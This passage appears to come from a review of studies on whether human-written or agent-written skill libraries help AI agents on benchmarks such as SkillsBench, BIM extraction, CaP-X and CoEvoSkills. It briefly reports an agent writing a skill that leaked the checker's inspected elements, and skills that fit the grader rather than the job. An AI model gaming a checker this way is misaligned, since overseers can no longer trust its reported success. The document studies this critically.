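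Zheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well each site supports APIs. They rate support as low for the forum and high for GitLab and the map. The later study doesn't fit this explanation well. In Hybrid-Agent, the forum had the largest gain from human-written APIs for four of the five models and tied for the largest gain for the fifth. The two studies used different harnesses and models, and may have used different sets of APIs.

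Better models have since scored higher without a library than earlier agents did with either kind. In Lou and colleagues' runs of SkillWeaver, GPT-5 averaged 39.2% with no library, more than GPT-4o with its own skills or SteP with its human-written workflows.

### Questions about building plans

Engineers and architects keep detailed digital models of buildings, but extracting information from them is hard because different programs use different names for the same property. One program records a door's width as Width, another as NominalWidth, and a German one as Breite. Someone who writes a function to look up door widths has to anticipate all of these names, while an agent that can run code can open the file and see which name it uses.

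*BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (Hellin, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ready-made functions help an agent extract information from building models. The agent writes Python code, runs it on the model, reads the output and tries again until it has an answer. The test used the same harness in three conditions. In one, the agent had only IfcOpenShell, an open-source package for reading building-model files. In the other two, it also had either human-written or automatically written functions.

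A team of seven language-model agents wrote the automatic functions. They worked through 513 practice questions and turned reusable code into functions, then tested and repaired them. The library held at most 16 functions, and the system removed those that agents rarely used or that seldom led to correct answers.

The test had 514 other questions, which a language model graded. Hellin and colleagues used two models from the same family and also tried giving the agent relevant pages of IfcOpenShell's documentation:

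| Added to the agent | GLM 4.7 | GLM 4.5 Air |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (N) | 56.0% | 25.7% |
| Human-written functions (H) | 55.4% | 15.4% |
| Automatically written functions (S) | 55.4% | 23.8% |
| Documentation | 56.6% | 30.6% |

With the stronger model, GLM 4.7, neither set of functions nor the documentation made a noticeable difference. With the weaker model, the human-written functions lowered the score by about 10 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The automatic functions made no clear difference, and the documentation raised the score by 4.9 percentage points.

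H, S and N are all available here, but S is below N for both models, so the retained shares from the formula (1.0 for GLM 4.7 and 5.4 for GLM 4.5 Air) are not meaningful. The gap H − S is a better summary. It is zero for GLM 4.7, the stronger model, and about −8 pp for GLM 4.5 Air.

The weaker model tended to call the human-written functions repeatedly without making progress until it ran out of attempts. It failed to answer about half of the questions with them, compared with a fifth without them. The prompt may have contributed, because it instructed the agent to prefer ready-made functions to its own code whenever they were available. An agent freer to ignore unhelpful functions might have had a smaller drop in performance.

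People developed their functions using two of the benchmark's 21 building projects, while the automatic system had 513 questions to practise on, probably from many more projects. The difference between the two sets of functions may therefore reflect the range of practice material more than people's ability to write functions. If GLM 4.7 wrote the automatic functions, the result for the weaker model is also evidence against the idea that functions from a stronger model reliably help.

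The documentation, also human-written, was the only addition that clearly helped. Explaining the software may sometimes be more useful than writing functions for it. This differs from the web study, in which only the strong model benefited from written instructions. But the texts had different purposes. Documentation fills gaps in a model's knowledge of a programming package, whereas the web instructions required GPT-5-nano to judge when and how to apply a procedure.

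Being able to run code repeatedly mattered far more than any library. With no additions, GLM 4.7 scored 19.1% when it could write and run only one program per question, 36.9 percentage points less than when it could keep trying. An earlier system by some of the same researchers could not retry in this way and relied on 29 hand-written functions. It answered 80% of a set of 99 questions that were easier to check, and 45% of its errors came from faulty or missing functions.

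These results come from one run per condition and one family of models. Hellin and colleagues think ready-made functions could work better where the data follow strict rules, as in automated checks against building codes.

### Robots with high-level and low-level functions

To pick up a red cube, a robot must find the cube in a camera image, work out its position in the room, choose a grip and calculate the angle of each joint. People can package much of this work as high-level functions, such as one that returns a suitable grip for a named object. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models depend on these functions when they write programs to control robots.

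The seven simulated tasks included stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. Twelve models attempted each task 100 times under each condition. When models had to write the whole program in one go, their average success rate was higher with the human-made high-level functions than with the low-level functions these were built on. The low-level condition included usage examples, and models did even worse without them.

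Feedback largely removed this advantage for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the test. With feedback, the model could run a program, read a description of what had changed in the scene and write another. Using only low-level functions, it did better with feedback than it had with high-level functions and a single attempt, and it could match its performance with high-level functions and the same feedback. Ready-made functions also mattered less with feedback in the work on building models.

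Fu and colleagues then added a library of model-written functions. They collected the successful low-level programs from all twelve models and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out code that recurred and wasn't specific to one task. This produced nine functions.

With feedback held constant, these conditions approximate a three-arm test of low-level functions alone (N), human-made high-level functions (H), and low-level functions plus the nine model-written ones (S). Low-level functions alone could match the high-level ones, so H − N would be about zero. If the nine functions helped at all, R would also be close to zero, which would be the worst result for human authors in any of these fields.

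That reading is too harsh, because the test conditions were not equal. The nine functions came from successful solutions to the same seven tasks that the researchers used for the test, and they drew on the work of twelve models, not just the agent's own. The low-level conditions also included usage examples that the high-level ones lacked.

The complete system, which combines feedback, the nine functions and several parallel attempts at each program, did about as well as or better than human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. This result doesn't compare libraries, because the human-written programs were complete solutions to the tasks. Seven of the researchers wrote them and debugged them until they succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. Each human-written program then had to work in a single run, while the agent could look at the result and correct its mistakes.

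In tests with real robots, Fu and colleagues noticed that the models almost always wrote their own functions for converting between coordinate systems and occasionally got them wrong, so the researchers supplied these functions themselves. A person who maintains a fixed library could likewise watch which functions agents keep rewriting and add checked versions.

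## Skills written before the agent has tried the task

The human-written libraries in the coding, web and robot experiments were mostly functions. SkillsBench instead tests SKILL.md folders, with agents that already have a command line. Human-written skills raised these agents' success rate by 16.6 percentage points on average, whereas the ready-made functions in the office study gave no improvement over a shell alone. SkillsBench agents that wrote their own skills did worse than agents with no skills.

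That loss is weaker evidence for human authors than it seems, because the agents had to write their skills without trying the task or seeing any results, while the human authors could test theirs first.

### How people chose the 87 tasks

Li and colleagues released SkillsBench in February 2026 and expanded it in June. For the June edition, 142 contributors submitted 400 tasks, and maintainers accepted 87, covering eight fields. One task is to compare hedge funds' holdings in two quarters, using their filings with the US financial regulator. Another is to calculate the mass of a 3D-printed part from a file describing its shape. The contributors estimated that a specialist without AI would need more than an hour for 81 of the tasks, and more than four hours for 28 of those.

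Each task comes with its own data, a reference solution and a checker for the agent's output. The checkers are deterministic (the same output always gets the same verdict), and grading involves no language model. The task description never names a skill, so the agent has to choose from the catalogue on its own.

The maintainers checked submissions for leakage and ran agents on them with and without the skills. They rejected tasks where the skills made no measurable difference.

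### What human-written skills added

The June edition covers 18 agents, each a model paired with a harness. Every agent attempted every task three times with the human-written skills (H) and three times without (N). The average success rate rose from 33.9% without the skills to 50.5% with them, and all 18 agents improved.

The gains ranged from 4.1 pp for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 pp for GLM 5.1. The nine agents that scored between 25% and 40% without skills gained the most, 20 pp on average. The three agents below 25% and the six above 40% each averaged a 13 pp gain as a group. The weakest agents may struggle to follow a specialist procedure, while the strongest already know more of what it contains. GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, still improved from 51.5% to 67.3% in one harness and from 46.8% to 66.5% in another.

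The harness also affected how much a model gained from skills. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 pp in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, but only 11.1 pp in the open-source OpenHands, although its scores without skills were almost equal in the two harnesses.

The gains varied by field as well:

| Field | Tasks | Without skills | With human-written skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 pp |
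| Media production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 pp |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 pp |
| Industrial systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 pp |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 pp |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 pp |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 pp |
| Mathematics and planning | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 pp |

Each field has so few tasks that the exact order is not very reliable. Still, the low positions of software engineering and mathematics are plausible, because models' training data contains a great deal of both.

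A flood-risk task shows how a skill can help an agent that already writes good code. The agent has to use US Geological Survey records to find the river stations that flooded. Without the skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. The skill names the survey's standard method (the Log-Pearson Type III distribution) and the function calls needed to apply it. Agents with the skill succeeded in 68.5% of attempts.

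Any of these agents could write either calculation in a minute, but they didn't know which one the profession uses. The instructions in SkillsBench contain such decisions, which an agent can't reliably work out from the task. That probably explains much of the contrast with the office study, where both libraries held programs that the model could easily write again.

### Why 16.6 points is probably too high

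A benchmark can reasonably reject tasks on which skills made no difference, because such tasks reveal little about skills, but rejecting them raises the average gain. Suppose an office writes 100 skills, of which 60 each add 20 percentage points and 40 do nothing. The office gains 12 points on average across its tasks, but a benchmark that dropped the 40 would report 20. Li and colleagues don't report how many submissions were rejected for this reason alone, so readers can't correct for it.

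They also selected skills for quality. On their own scale of 0 to 12, the skills in the benchmark averaged 10.1, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills. They describe the benchmark as an optimistic scenario.

The skill writers' knowledge of the test tasks is another problem. According to Li and colleagues, the skills came from public repositories or contributors' earlier experience, independently of the benchmark. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the February edition, disputes this. The contributors' guide asked for skills as part of each submission, and every skill file that the reviewers examined came from the person who wrote the task. The skill for the hedge fund task included a script for comparing the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters used in the task. The script did not contain the answer, but it fitted that task unusually well.

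The hedge fund task has one of the largest gains in the June edition, from 0% to 68.5%. Ten such tasks, with an average gain of 67 pp, account for almost half of the total improvement. The average gain on the other 77 tasks is about 10 pp. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on a few close matches between skill and task, though the lower figure isn't a better estimate of the true effect, since some of the ten skills may simply be excellent.

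For the safety design, a close match between skill and task is sometimes realistic. Someone who writes a skill for the Monday spreadsheet knows the job in detail, and next Monday's file will look much like the last one. The benchmark's gain is therefore more credible for routine work than for jobs nobody has anticipated.

### Long skills and harmful skills

The average gain was 18.0 pp for tasks that came with one skill, 19.0 pp for those with two or three, and 10.1 pp for those with four or more. The February edition showed a similar drop. However, contributors may have supplied more skills for more complicated tasks, so the number of skills may not have caused the smaller gain.

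The evidence on length is weaker. In the June edition, the shortest quarter of skill sets added 19.0 pp and the next quarter added 21.5 pp. Longer ones added 14.5 pp, except the longest 5%, which added only 0.7 pp. In the February edition, the three shorter groups ranked in the opposite order. Only the poor result for the longest group appears in both editions, and in June it is based on five tasks.

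On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the human-written skills. The losses were small. The largest was 7.4 pp, which amounts to four fewer successes in 54 attempts, so chance could explain some of them. Still, when Li and colleagues compared attempts with and without the skills, they found recurring problems:

- Some skills prescribed a sophisticated method where a simple one would do. In a task on adaptive cruise control, agents turned to heavier optimisation procedures and missed an easier route to a valid answer.
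- Other skills led agents away from a better approach of their own, for example in a task on scheduling exams.
- A few required a specialised program that the agents could not debug. This happened in a task about writing rules to detect data theft on a network.

Li and colleagues recommend that every skill state when it does not apply and include a simpler fallback. People can add both to a fixed library once they notice the problem.

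The February edition contained a much worse case, a task about merging classification trees in which the human-written skill lowered the success rate by 39.3 percentage points. The June edition no longer includes that task, and leaving it out raises the average gain by about half a percentage point.

### The self-written arm

Li and colleagues tested self-written skills with three of the agents. First, an agent received the task description, the task's files and skill-creator, Anthropic's skill for writing skills. The agent was told to write one or more skill folders that would help with this type of task, but not to solve the task itself. A new session then attempted the task with only those folders and no access to the reasoning behind them.

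All three agents scored lower with their own skills (S) than without any (N):

| Agent | N | S | H | S − N | H − N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% | −8.1 pp | +18.2 pp |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% | −11.3 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% | −11.5 pp | +24.8 pp |

By the rule of thumb for paired results, each difference has a standard error of about 5 percentage points or less. The gains from human-written skills are far too large to be due to chance. The losses are each around two standard errors, and they are not fully independent because the three agents worked on the same tasks.

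Neither missing attempts nor reasoning settings can explain the losses in the self-written arm. That arm is missing 3 of 261 attempts for two of the agents and 8 for Gemini, but the scores would be only 1 to 3 pp higher if every missing attempt had succeeded. Opus had a higher reasoning setting in this arm than without skills, which should have helped it.

The retained share is meaningless here because S is below N. The gap H − S is 26 to 36 percentage points, the largest in favour of human authors in any experiment covered so far. Whether this gap measures the quality of the writing depends on what happened to the skills after the agents wrote them.

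### What went wrong with the agents' skills

Li and colleagues examined twelve attempts in detail to find the causes. They chose cases with extreme differences between the arms, so the sample shows what can go wrong but not how often.

The most common problem was that the agents didn't read the skills they had written. In 10 of the 12 audited attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned its self-written folders. The same two agents opened the human-written skills in 99% and 90% of their attempts. The harnesses present human-written skills through their usual catalogue, but the self-written ones apparently did not reach the agents in the same way. An agent's failure is not evidence that a skill was bad if the agent never opened it.

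If Codex and Gemini CLI usually left the skill folders unopened, they should have scored about the same as without skills, but they lost more than 11 percentage points. Perhaps the agents opened the folders more often in attempts outside the audit, or the runs with and without skills differed in some way unrelated to the skills. Until someone explains this loss, its size is a poor measure of how well agents write skills.

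In Claude Code, writing skills sometimes interfered with solving the task, since both stages ran inside the same attempt. On a task about converting a 3D model, the agent produced and checked a correct file during the writing stage, but left it in a temporary folder because its instructions told it not to solve the task. The log ends with the SKILL.md unfinished, so the agent never reached the solving stage. Agents with no skills and agents with human-written skills both passed this task.

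Other failures came from the skills' content. In 3d-scan-calc, the task about the mass of a printed part, the self-written skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the measurements were in millimetres, and it included a script to convert them. In two attempts, the agent ran the script without questioning it and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, although every other step was correct. The human-written skill included a warning against this assumption.

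Ten days after these runs, the maintainers changed the checker so that it also accepted answers based on millimetres. The agent's reading was therefore defensible, and part of the human skill's value came from using the reading that the checker accepted at the time. But the case also illustrates a general danger of storing skills. An agent that makes an assumption during a task may reconsider it after noticing an absurd result, but once the assumption is part of a trusted script, a later agent may never examine it.

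A similar problem occurred in a task on measuring vital signs by radar. The agent's script accepted implausible results because its limits were too loose, while the human-written procedure included a second calculation to check the result.

The self-written skills' clearest success was a case of leakage. The task was to repair a web page whose elements jumped around as it loaded. Claude Code passed with its own skill and failed with the human-written one. Claude Code had written its skill in the same environment where the checker would later grade its repair. The skill named the faulty components, listed every page element that the checker inspected and gave the order of repairs, so it would be of little use on any other web page.

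### Two authors with different advantages

The agents that wrote their own skills could read the test task first, which should have helped, but the human contributors had several larger advantages. They supplied the task, the reference solution and the checker, and their checklist required them to test the task with an agent both with and without the skills. They could therefore see where an agent failed and revise the skill before anyone measured its effect.

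The skills reflected this knowledge. Li and colleagues studied the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that some of the skills specified the exact file format that the checker inspected or a property that it tested. A writer who has never seen a result cannot easily know which details will matter.

Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes additions to the same tool that help authors write tests for a skill and measure whether an edit improved it. An agent told not to solve the task has little chance to use them. Lin and colleagues drop that restriction when they test MUSE-Autoskill on SkillsBench tasks. Their agent writes a skill only after it has made a usable attempt at the task.

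The self-written arm is a poor model of a self-growing library because the agent wrote its skills before trying the task. Voyager stored a function only after it had worked in the game, and the office agents saved programs while doing real tasks. Nobody reviewed the self-written skills, either. Under the safety design, someone would read them first, and a reviewer who knew the units in 3d-scan-calc could have corrected the script in a few seconds.

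### The smaller loss in February

The February edition had found a much smaller effect. Li and colleagues ran self-written skills with five agents on 84 tasks:

| Agent | N | S | S − N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 30.6% | 32.0% | +1.4 pp |
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0 pp |
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 22.0% | 21.6% | −0.4 pp |
| Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 17.3% | 15.2% | −2.1 pp |
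| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 30.6% | 25.0% | −5.6 pp |

The average effect is −1.3 percentage points, mostly because of Codex. The other four agents average −0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Human-written skills added 16.2 points across seven agents in that edition, almost the same as in June.

The February version used a single session. The task description ended with instructions to write one to five skill documents, save them, and then use them to solve the task. The agent still had the documents in its context when it solved the task, so it did not need to find them or reconstruct what they meant, and nothing stopped it from moving on to the solution.

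The June version separated writing the skills from solving the task, added skill-creator, and forbade the writing agent to solve the task. These changes gave the skills more ways to fail, which probably explains part of the larger loss. The models and some of the tasks also changed, so the increase in the loss doesn't measure the protocol's effect alone.

In the February version, the agents in effect wrote detailed notes before starting work, and the notes did not help. The June version instead tests whether a new agent can use skills written in another session. This is closer to how a library works, but problems with opening the skills make the result hard to interpret.

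Neither result shows that self-written skills reduce performance by recording wrong or overly specific rules, although Jiang and colleagues cite the February figure as evidence of this in their survey of agent skills. An average loss of 1.3 pp, mostly from one agent, is too small to establish it. Li and colleagues concluded in February that effective skills need human expertise, but they are more cautious in the June edition. There they acknowledge that the loss combines the effects of skill quality, problems in finding the skills, and interference between the two stages.

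### Skills that the model cannot overlook

Putting a skill's text directly into the prompt avoids the problem of unopened skills. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, did this with 56 tasks, divided equally among data cleaning, database querying, statistical analysis and structured report writing. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each kind of task. Nobody edited the skills, and the agent did not revise them after testing.

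Nine model configurations then answered each task three times, with and without the matching skill. They succeeded on 68.3% of the tasks without it and 67.5% with it, a difference of −0.8 percentage points (95% interval −3.8 to +2.0). Every model had the whole skill in its prompt, so the skill did not fail to help because models never opened it.

Huang also tested whether the skills' extra length was cancelling out a benefit from their content. In a control condition, models given instructions of the same length and format about setting up office supplies scored 66.9%, only 0.6 pp below their score with the relevant data science skill (95% interval −2.2 to +3.4). Removing the examples, the reference notes or both also made no reliable difference.

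The choice of tasks may partly explain the lack of a measured gain. The models already succeeded on 97.6% of the reporting tasks and 88.9% of the database tasks, which left little room for improvement. In statistics, they scored 29.4% without the skill and 28.6% with it, possibly because their main difficulty was calculating correctly. Only 17 of the 56 tasks were neither very easy nor very hard. On those, the estimated effect was −2.6 percentage points, with an interval from −11.1 to +5.2, which is too wide to rule out a useful gain.

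The success rate on data cleaning, which had the most room for improvement, fell from 57.1% to 50.8%. One task asked for missing ages to be filled with the median, but the skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value when fewer than 30% were missing. A model with those notes in its prompt followed them and failed. The same could happen with the Monday spreadsheet if a general rule about missing amounts overrode what the sales office had asked for. Adding a sentence that gave the task priority over the skill fixed some of these failures but caused others, and the overall score rose by 1.2 percentage points, within the margin of error.

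This experiment supports the February result more than the June one. Untested, general advice from a model seems to make little difference when given to another model. The experiment didn't include human-written skills, so it provides no evidence that better skills would have raised these scores. The models also answered in a single step, without running code or seeing errors, and most were at least a year old at the time of the study. Agents that can test their work might notice and discard a bad rule, as GPT-5 probably did with written steps on the web tasks.

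### Instruction files in code repositories

Many software projects now keep a file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how the code is organised and how to build and test it. Developers can write the file themselves or have a model generate it from the code, so human-written and model-written versions of the same kind of document can be compared.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tests developer-written and model-written files with four coding agents, on SWE-bench and on a new set of tasks called CTXBench. The new tasks come from recent issues in less popular projects, so the models are less likely to have memorised the answers. Each of these projects already had a developer-written file. Developer-written files slightly raised the success rate and model-written files slightly lowered it, but neither effect was statistically significant.

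The agents generally followed the instructions. They ran more tests and explored more of the code, which added steps and cost to every task. But the files did not work well as an overview of the project, perhaps because an agent with a shell can read the code for itself. The study recommends limiting such files to specific instructions that are not already in the codebase.

Human authors have a much smaller advantage here than in SkillsBench, and much of the difference is probably due to the type of knowledge they supply. A repository summary repeats what the agent can look up, whoever writes it. The flood-risk skill supplied a professional convention that the task's files didn't contain. For people who maintain a fixed library, time is better spent recording such conventions, like the sales office's rule against estimating missing amounts, than describing files the agent can open.

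## Skills written from the agent's own attempts

The agents in SkillsBench had to write their skills before trying the task. In practice, an agent would more often write a skill afterwards, once it knew which commands had run and where it had gone wrong. Skills written afterwards are more useful. On tasks it could already solve at least sometimes, one agent did slightly better with its own skills than with human-written ones. But it had nothing to write down for tasks it had never solved, and most of the gain from human-written skills came on those tasks.

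### How MUSE-Autoskill learns from a success

Lin and colleagues tested the agent MUSE-Autoskill on 75 SkillsBench tasks in two phases. In the first phase, the agent tried each task without skills. If an attempt succeeded, the agent turned the record of that attempt into a SKILL.md file, occasionally with scripts. In the second phase, it received the skill and tried the same task five more times.

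One task was to fill in an Excel workbook with lookups and weighted averages without changing its formatting. Without skills, the agent solved this in one of five runs. The skill it wrote afterwards named the right Python package, listed the formula patterns, and added a final step that recalculates the results from the source data. With that skill, the agent solved the task in all five runs.

Of the 50 skill folders the agent wrote, only 4 contained tests that the system could run before registering the skill, and 45 contained nothing but a SKILL.md file. For skills without tests, the main evidence was the attempt they came from, which is weaker than a test. The agent can repair a skill later if using it produces a wrong result.

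The agent can add to its notes on a skill but never edits them. Copying the skill to another agent leaves the notes behind, so the new agent gets the procedure but not the experience recorded in them. Anyone who reviews such a library has to read the notes too, because an agent acts on them just as it acts on the skill.

### Three arms with one model

Lin and colleagues ran all three arms with MUSE-Autoskill, Codex and Claude Code. All three agents used GPT-5.5, including Claude Code, which normally runs on Anthropic's models. These are the average scores over five runs per task:

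| Agent | No skills (N) | Human-written skills (H) | Own skills (S) | H − N | S − N | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 46.95% | 59.67% | 53.42% | 12.72 pp | 6.47 pp | 2.0 |
| Codex | 44.80% | 57.58% | 47.52% | 12.78 pp | 2.72 pp | 4.7 |
| Claude Code | 42.43% | 56.15% | 44.27% | 13.72 pp | 1.84 pp | 7.5 |

Every agent improved with its own skills, whereas in SkillsBench all three agents scored lower with skills they wrote in advance. Human-written skills still added at least twice as much. They added about 13 pp for every agent, so the retained share differs almost entirely because the agents gained different amounts from their own skills. With 75 tasks, a gain of 2 or 3 pp could easily be chance, so the retained shares for Codex and Claude Code are very rough. The gap H − S is more reliable, and it favours human-written skills by 6 to 12 pp.

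### Tasks with and without a skill

MUSE-Autoskill wrote usable skills for only 47 of the 75 tasks (63%). In the self-written arm, Lin and colleagues scored it zero on the other 28. They publish separate scores for the 47 tasks, so readers can calculate the scores for the other 28 from the totals.

A task counts as 100 points here if the agent solves it in every run. Without skills, the agent earned 75 × 46.95 = 3,521 points on all 75 tasks and 47 × 74.92 = 3,521 points on the 47 for which it later had a skill, so it earned none on the other 28. With human-written skills, it earned 75 × 59.67 = 4,475 points on all 75 tasks and 47 × 81.17 = 3,815 on the same 47. The remaining 660 points give an average score of about 24% on the other 28.

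| Tasks | No skills | Human-written skills | Own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 with a self-written skill | 74.92% | 81.17% | 85.24% |
| 28 without one | about 0% | about 24% | 0% |
| All 75 | 46.95% | 59.67% | 53.42% |

On the 47 tasks, human-written skills added 6.25 pp and the agent's own added 10.32 pp, so R is 0.61, meaning people would keep about 61% of the gain. On the other 28, the agent's own library added nothing, so there was no gain to keep, but human-written skills added about 24 pp. Summed across all 75 tasks, human-written skills added 954 points, and 660 of them (69%) came from those 28 tasks.

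An overall R of 2.0 therefore combines two opposite results. The agent was probably at least as good as people at recording procedures it had already carried out. But people could also write down procedures the agent had never found, which outweighed any advantage the agent had.

The agent's advantage on the 47 tasks is less certain. It scored 4 pp higher with its own skills than with human-written ones, but the standard error is about 5 pp by the rule of thumb for paired results, or somewhat less because each task had five runs. The other two agents did slightly better with human-written skills even on tasks where they had their own (R was about 1.2 for Codex and 1.6 for Claude Code). By the same arithmetic, they scored about 26% with human-written skills on the remaining tasks.

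The way the tasks were divided also lowers R. The agent seems to have scored zero in every no-skill run on the 28 tasks, which suggests that the successes it learned from came from those same runs. If so, any task the agent solved once by luck was counted among the 47, which makes N for that group a little too high. If fresh runs gave an N of 70%, for example, R would rise from 0.61 to 0.73.

The self-written skills also saved time. On the 47 tasks, a typical run took 435 seconds with the agent's own skill, 756 with the human-written one and 729 with none. Writing a skill used about 364,000 tokens, and each later run used about 80,000 fewer than a run without skills, so after five uses the skill would have saved more tokens than were used to write it.

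An office that banned the agent's skills and used only human-written ones would probably lose about 2.5 percentage points. Human-written skills alone scored 59.7%, while using the agent's skills for the 47 tasks and human-written skills for the other 28 would score about 62.2%. The safety design could avoid this loss if people checked the agent's skills and accepted the good ones.

### Giving the skills to Hermes

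Lin and colleagues next gave the skills to a different agent, Hermes, without adapting them. Hermes also ran on GPT-5.5, so the skills moved to a new harness but not to a new model, as Voyager's library had when AutoGPT received it. The results were much clearer this time:

| Skills given to Hermes | All 75 tasks | The 47 tasks with a MUSE skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 59.0% |
| Human-written | 48.0% | 64.3% |
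| Written by MUSE-Autoskill | 51.9% | 82.8% |
| Written by Claude Code | 46.0% | not reported |
| Written by Codex | 37.0% | not reported |

Hermes scored higher with MUSE's skills than with human-written ones, even though 28 of the 75 tasks counted as zero for MUSE. On the other 47 tasks, MUSE's skills added 23.8 percentage points and human-written skills added 5.3, so R is 0.22, compared with 0.74 across all 75 tasks. With MUSE's skills, Hermes came close to the 85.2% that MUSE-Autoskill scored with them.

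The source of the skills mattered a great deal. Codex's skills covered as many tasks as MUSE's but did not help Hermes. The reason is probably not that Codex wrote more scripts, which might depend on its own harness, because Claude Code's folders contained scripts even more often and its skills raised Hermes's score by almost 9 percentage points.

The results for Hermes show how much human authors might miss if they never saw a successful attempt. But they don't show whether the skills would work on a new task, because Hermes attempted the same tasks that MUSE-Autoskill had learned from.

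### A skill or a remembered solution

When an agent solves a task and then writes down how it did so, the resulting file can be close to a worked solution. Even without the answer, a list of the commands that worked, the right file paths and the required output format may be enough for the next attempt to succeed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retesting on the same task may exaggerate the gain.

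They inspected all 50 skill folders for leakage and found no expected outputs, instructions tied to a task's identifier or use of the checker's files. But some skills contained fixed file names, folder paths or number ranges from the original attempt. A skill for the Monday spreadsheet might treat a total outside 40,000 to 60,000 as an error because the first file's total fell in that range. It would pass a retest on that file but reject a correct December total that fell outside the range.

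One skill lowered the agent's success rate even on the task it was written from, controlling the temperature in a simulated building. The agent succeeded in four of five runs without skills, but in only one of five with this skill. The skill recorded a calibration method that had suited the random noise in one successful run, and the method sometimes produced unstable settings when the noise differed.

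Lin and colleagues argue that because MUSE's skills transfer to Hermes, they hold knowledge of the field and don't merely suit MUSE's harness. On a cruise-control task, for example, Hermes improved from 20% to 60% with MUSE's skill. This shows that the skill works outside MUSE's harness, but it could still be a remembered solution, which would help any agent that attempted the same task.

The method also needs a way to recognise successful attempts. The 28 tasks without a skill are those on which the agent scored zero, so the benchmark checker's scores probably determined which attempts were saved. Few offices have such a checker. An agent that had to judge its own work would sometimes save a wrong procedure, and a person reviewing the library would have to catch it.

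Human authors had some of the same advantages in SkillsBench, because they wrote the tasks and could fit their skills to the checker. So neither arm shows how well a library prepares an agent for work its author has not seen. The comparison is a better measure of how well each author can describe a known job.

### Revising skills until they pass

Several systems in 2026 keep revising a skill until the agent passes the task. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for such a system, concluding that agents can write better skills than people. With Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on 85 SkillsBench tasks, the agent scored 30.6% without skills, 53.5% with the human-written ones and 71.1% with its own, which gives an R of 0.57.

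CoEvoSkills, also known as EvoSkills, writes a skill and uses it to attempt the task. A separate session of the same model then writes tests for the output without seeing the skill or the benchmark's own tests. If the output fails, this session explains what went wrong and the system revises the skill. Once the output passes these tests, the benchmark's checker runs the skill in a fresh environment and returns only a pass or a fail. After a fail, the separate session writes harder tests and the process continues, for up to five rounds with the benchmark's checker. The system keeps the best version of the skill.

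The agent's score rose with repeated attempts. In the first round, before any feedback, it did about as well as with no skill, but it reached 44% by round 2 and 63% by round 3. Three other methods of writing skills, none of which used the checker's verdicts, scored between 31% and 34%.

The comparison with people is harder to interpret. The system revised each skill for one task and for the model that would use it, and was then scored on that same task. The agent could keep trying until its own model succeeded, and it started with background documents on the task's subject. People had written the benchmark's skills for any agent that might need them, but they knew everything about the checker, while the agent learned only whether it had passed.

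Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower score of human-written skills to a mismatch between how people and models work. Their main example is natural science, where human-written skills lowered their agent's score. Yet in the June edition of SkillsBench, natural science gained more from human-written skills than any other field. The two studies used different tasks and models, but a general mismatch should persist across those differences.

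A later study, *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), provides a better check. It ran CoEvoSkills beside two similar systems, SkillRevise and the study's own SkillPlumber. All three started from the same model-written skills, and GPT-5.5 in Codex then tried the 87 tasks of the June edition. It had solved 39 with no skill and 35 with the initial skills, which left 52 failures for the three systems to try to repair.

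SkillPlumber looks for the instruction that caused a failure. After each failed run, one model labels every instruction in the skill as followed, not followed or irrelevant to that run. A second model assesses whether the agent would have done better by following an instruction it ignored, or whether an instruction it followed was wrong. It revises the skill, predicts what the change will do and checks the prediction against the next run.

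All three systems stop as soon as a task passes, so a lucky run can look like a repair. Tan and colleagues tested this by running each final skill three more times:

| Skill | Tasks solved during revision, of 52 | Average solved when run again |
|---|---|---|
| Initial skill, not revised | 0 | 7.0 |
| SkillRevise | 17 | 7.3 |
| CoEvoSkills | 17 | 13.0 |
| SkillPlumber | 24 | 22.0 |

SkillRevise's apparent gain almost vanished because its revised skills did no better than the original ones. CoEvoSkills kept most of its gain, and SkillPlumber kept nearly all of its gain. Extra attempts can solve many tasks without any revision. When the agent tried all 87 tasks five more times with the unrevised skills, it solved 48 of them at least once.

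Tan and colleagues did not test human-written skills, but the June edition of SkillsBench tested the same model and harness on the same 87 tasks. It reported 46.8% with no skills, close to Tan and colleagues' 44.8%, and 66.5% with human-written skills. Even if all 35 tasks that passed with the initial skills passed every time, CoEvoSkills would average at most 35 + 13 = 48 tasks, or 55.2%, and SkillPlumber at most 57 tasks, or 65.5%.

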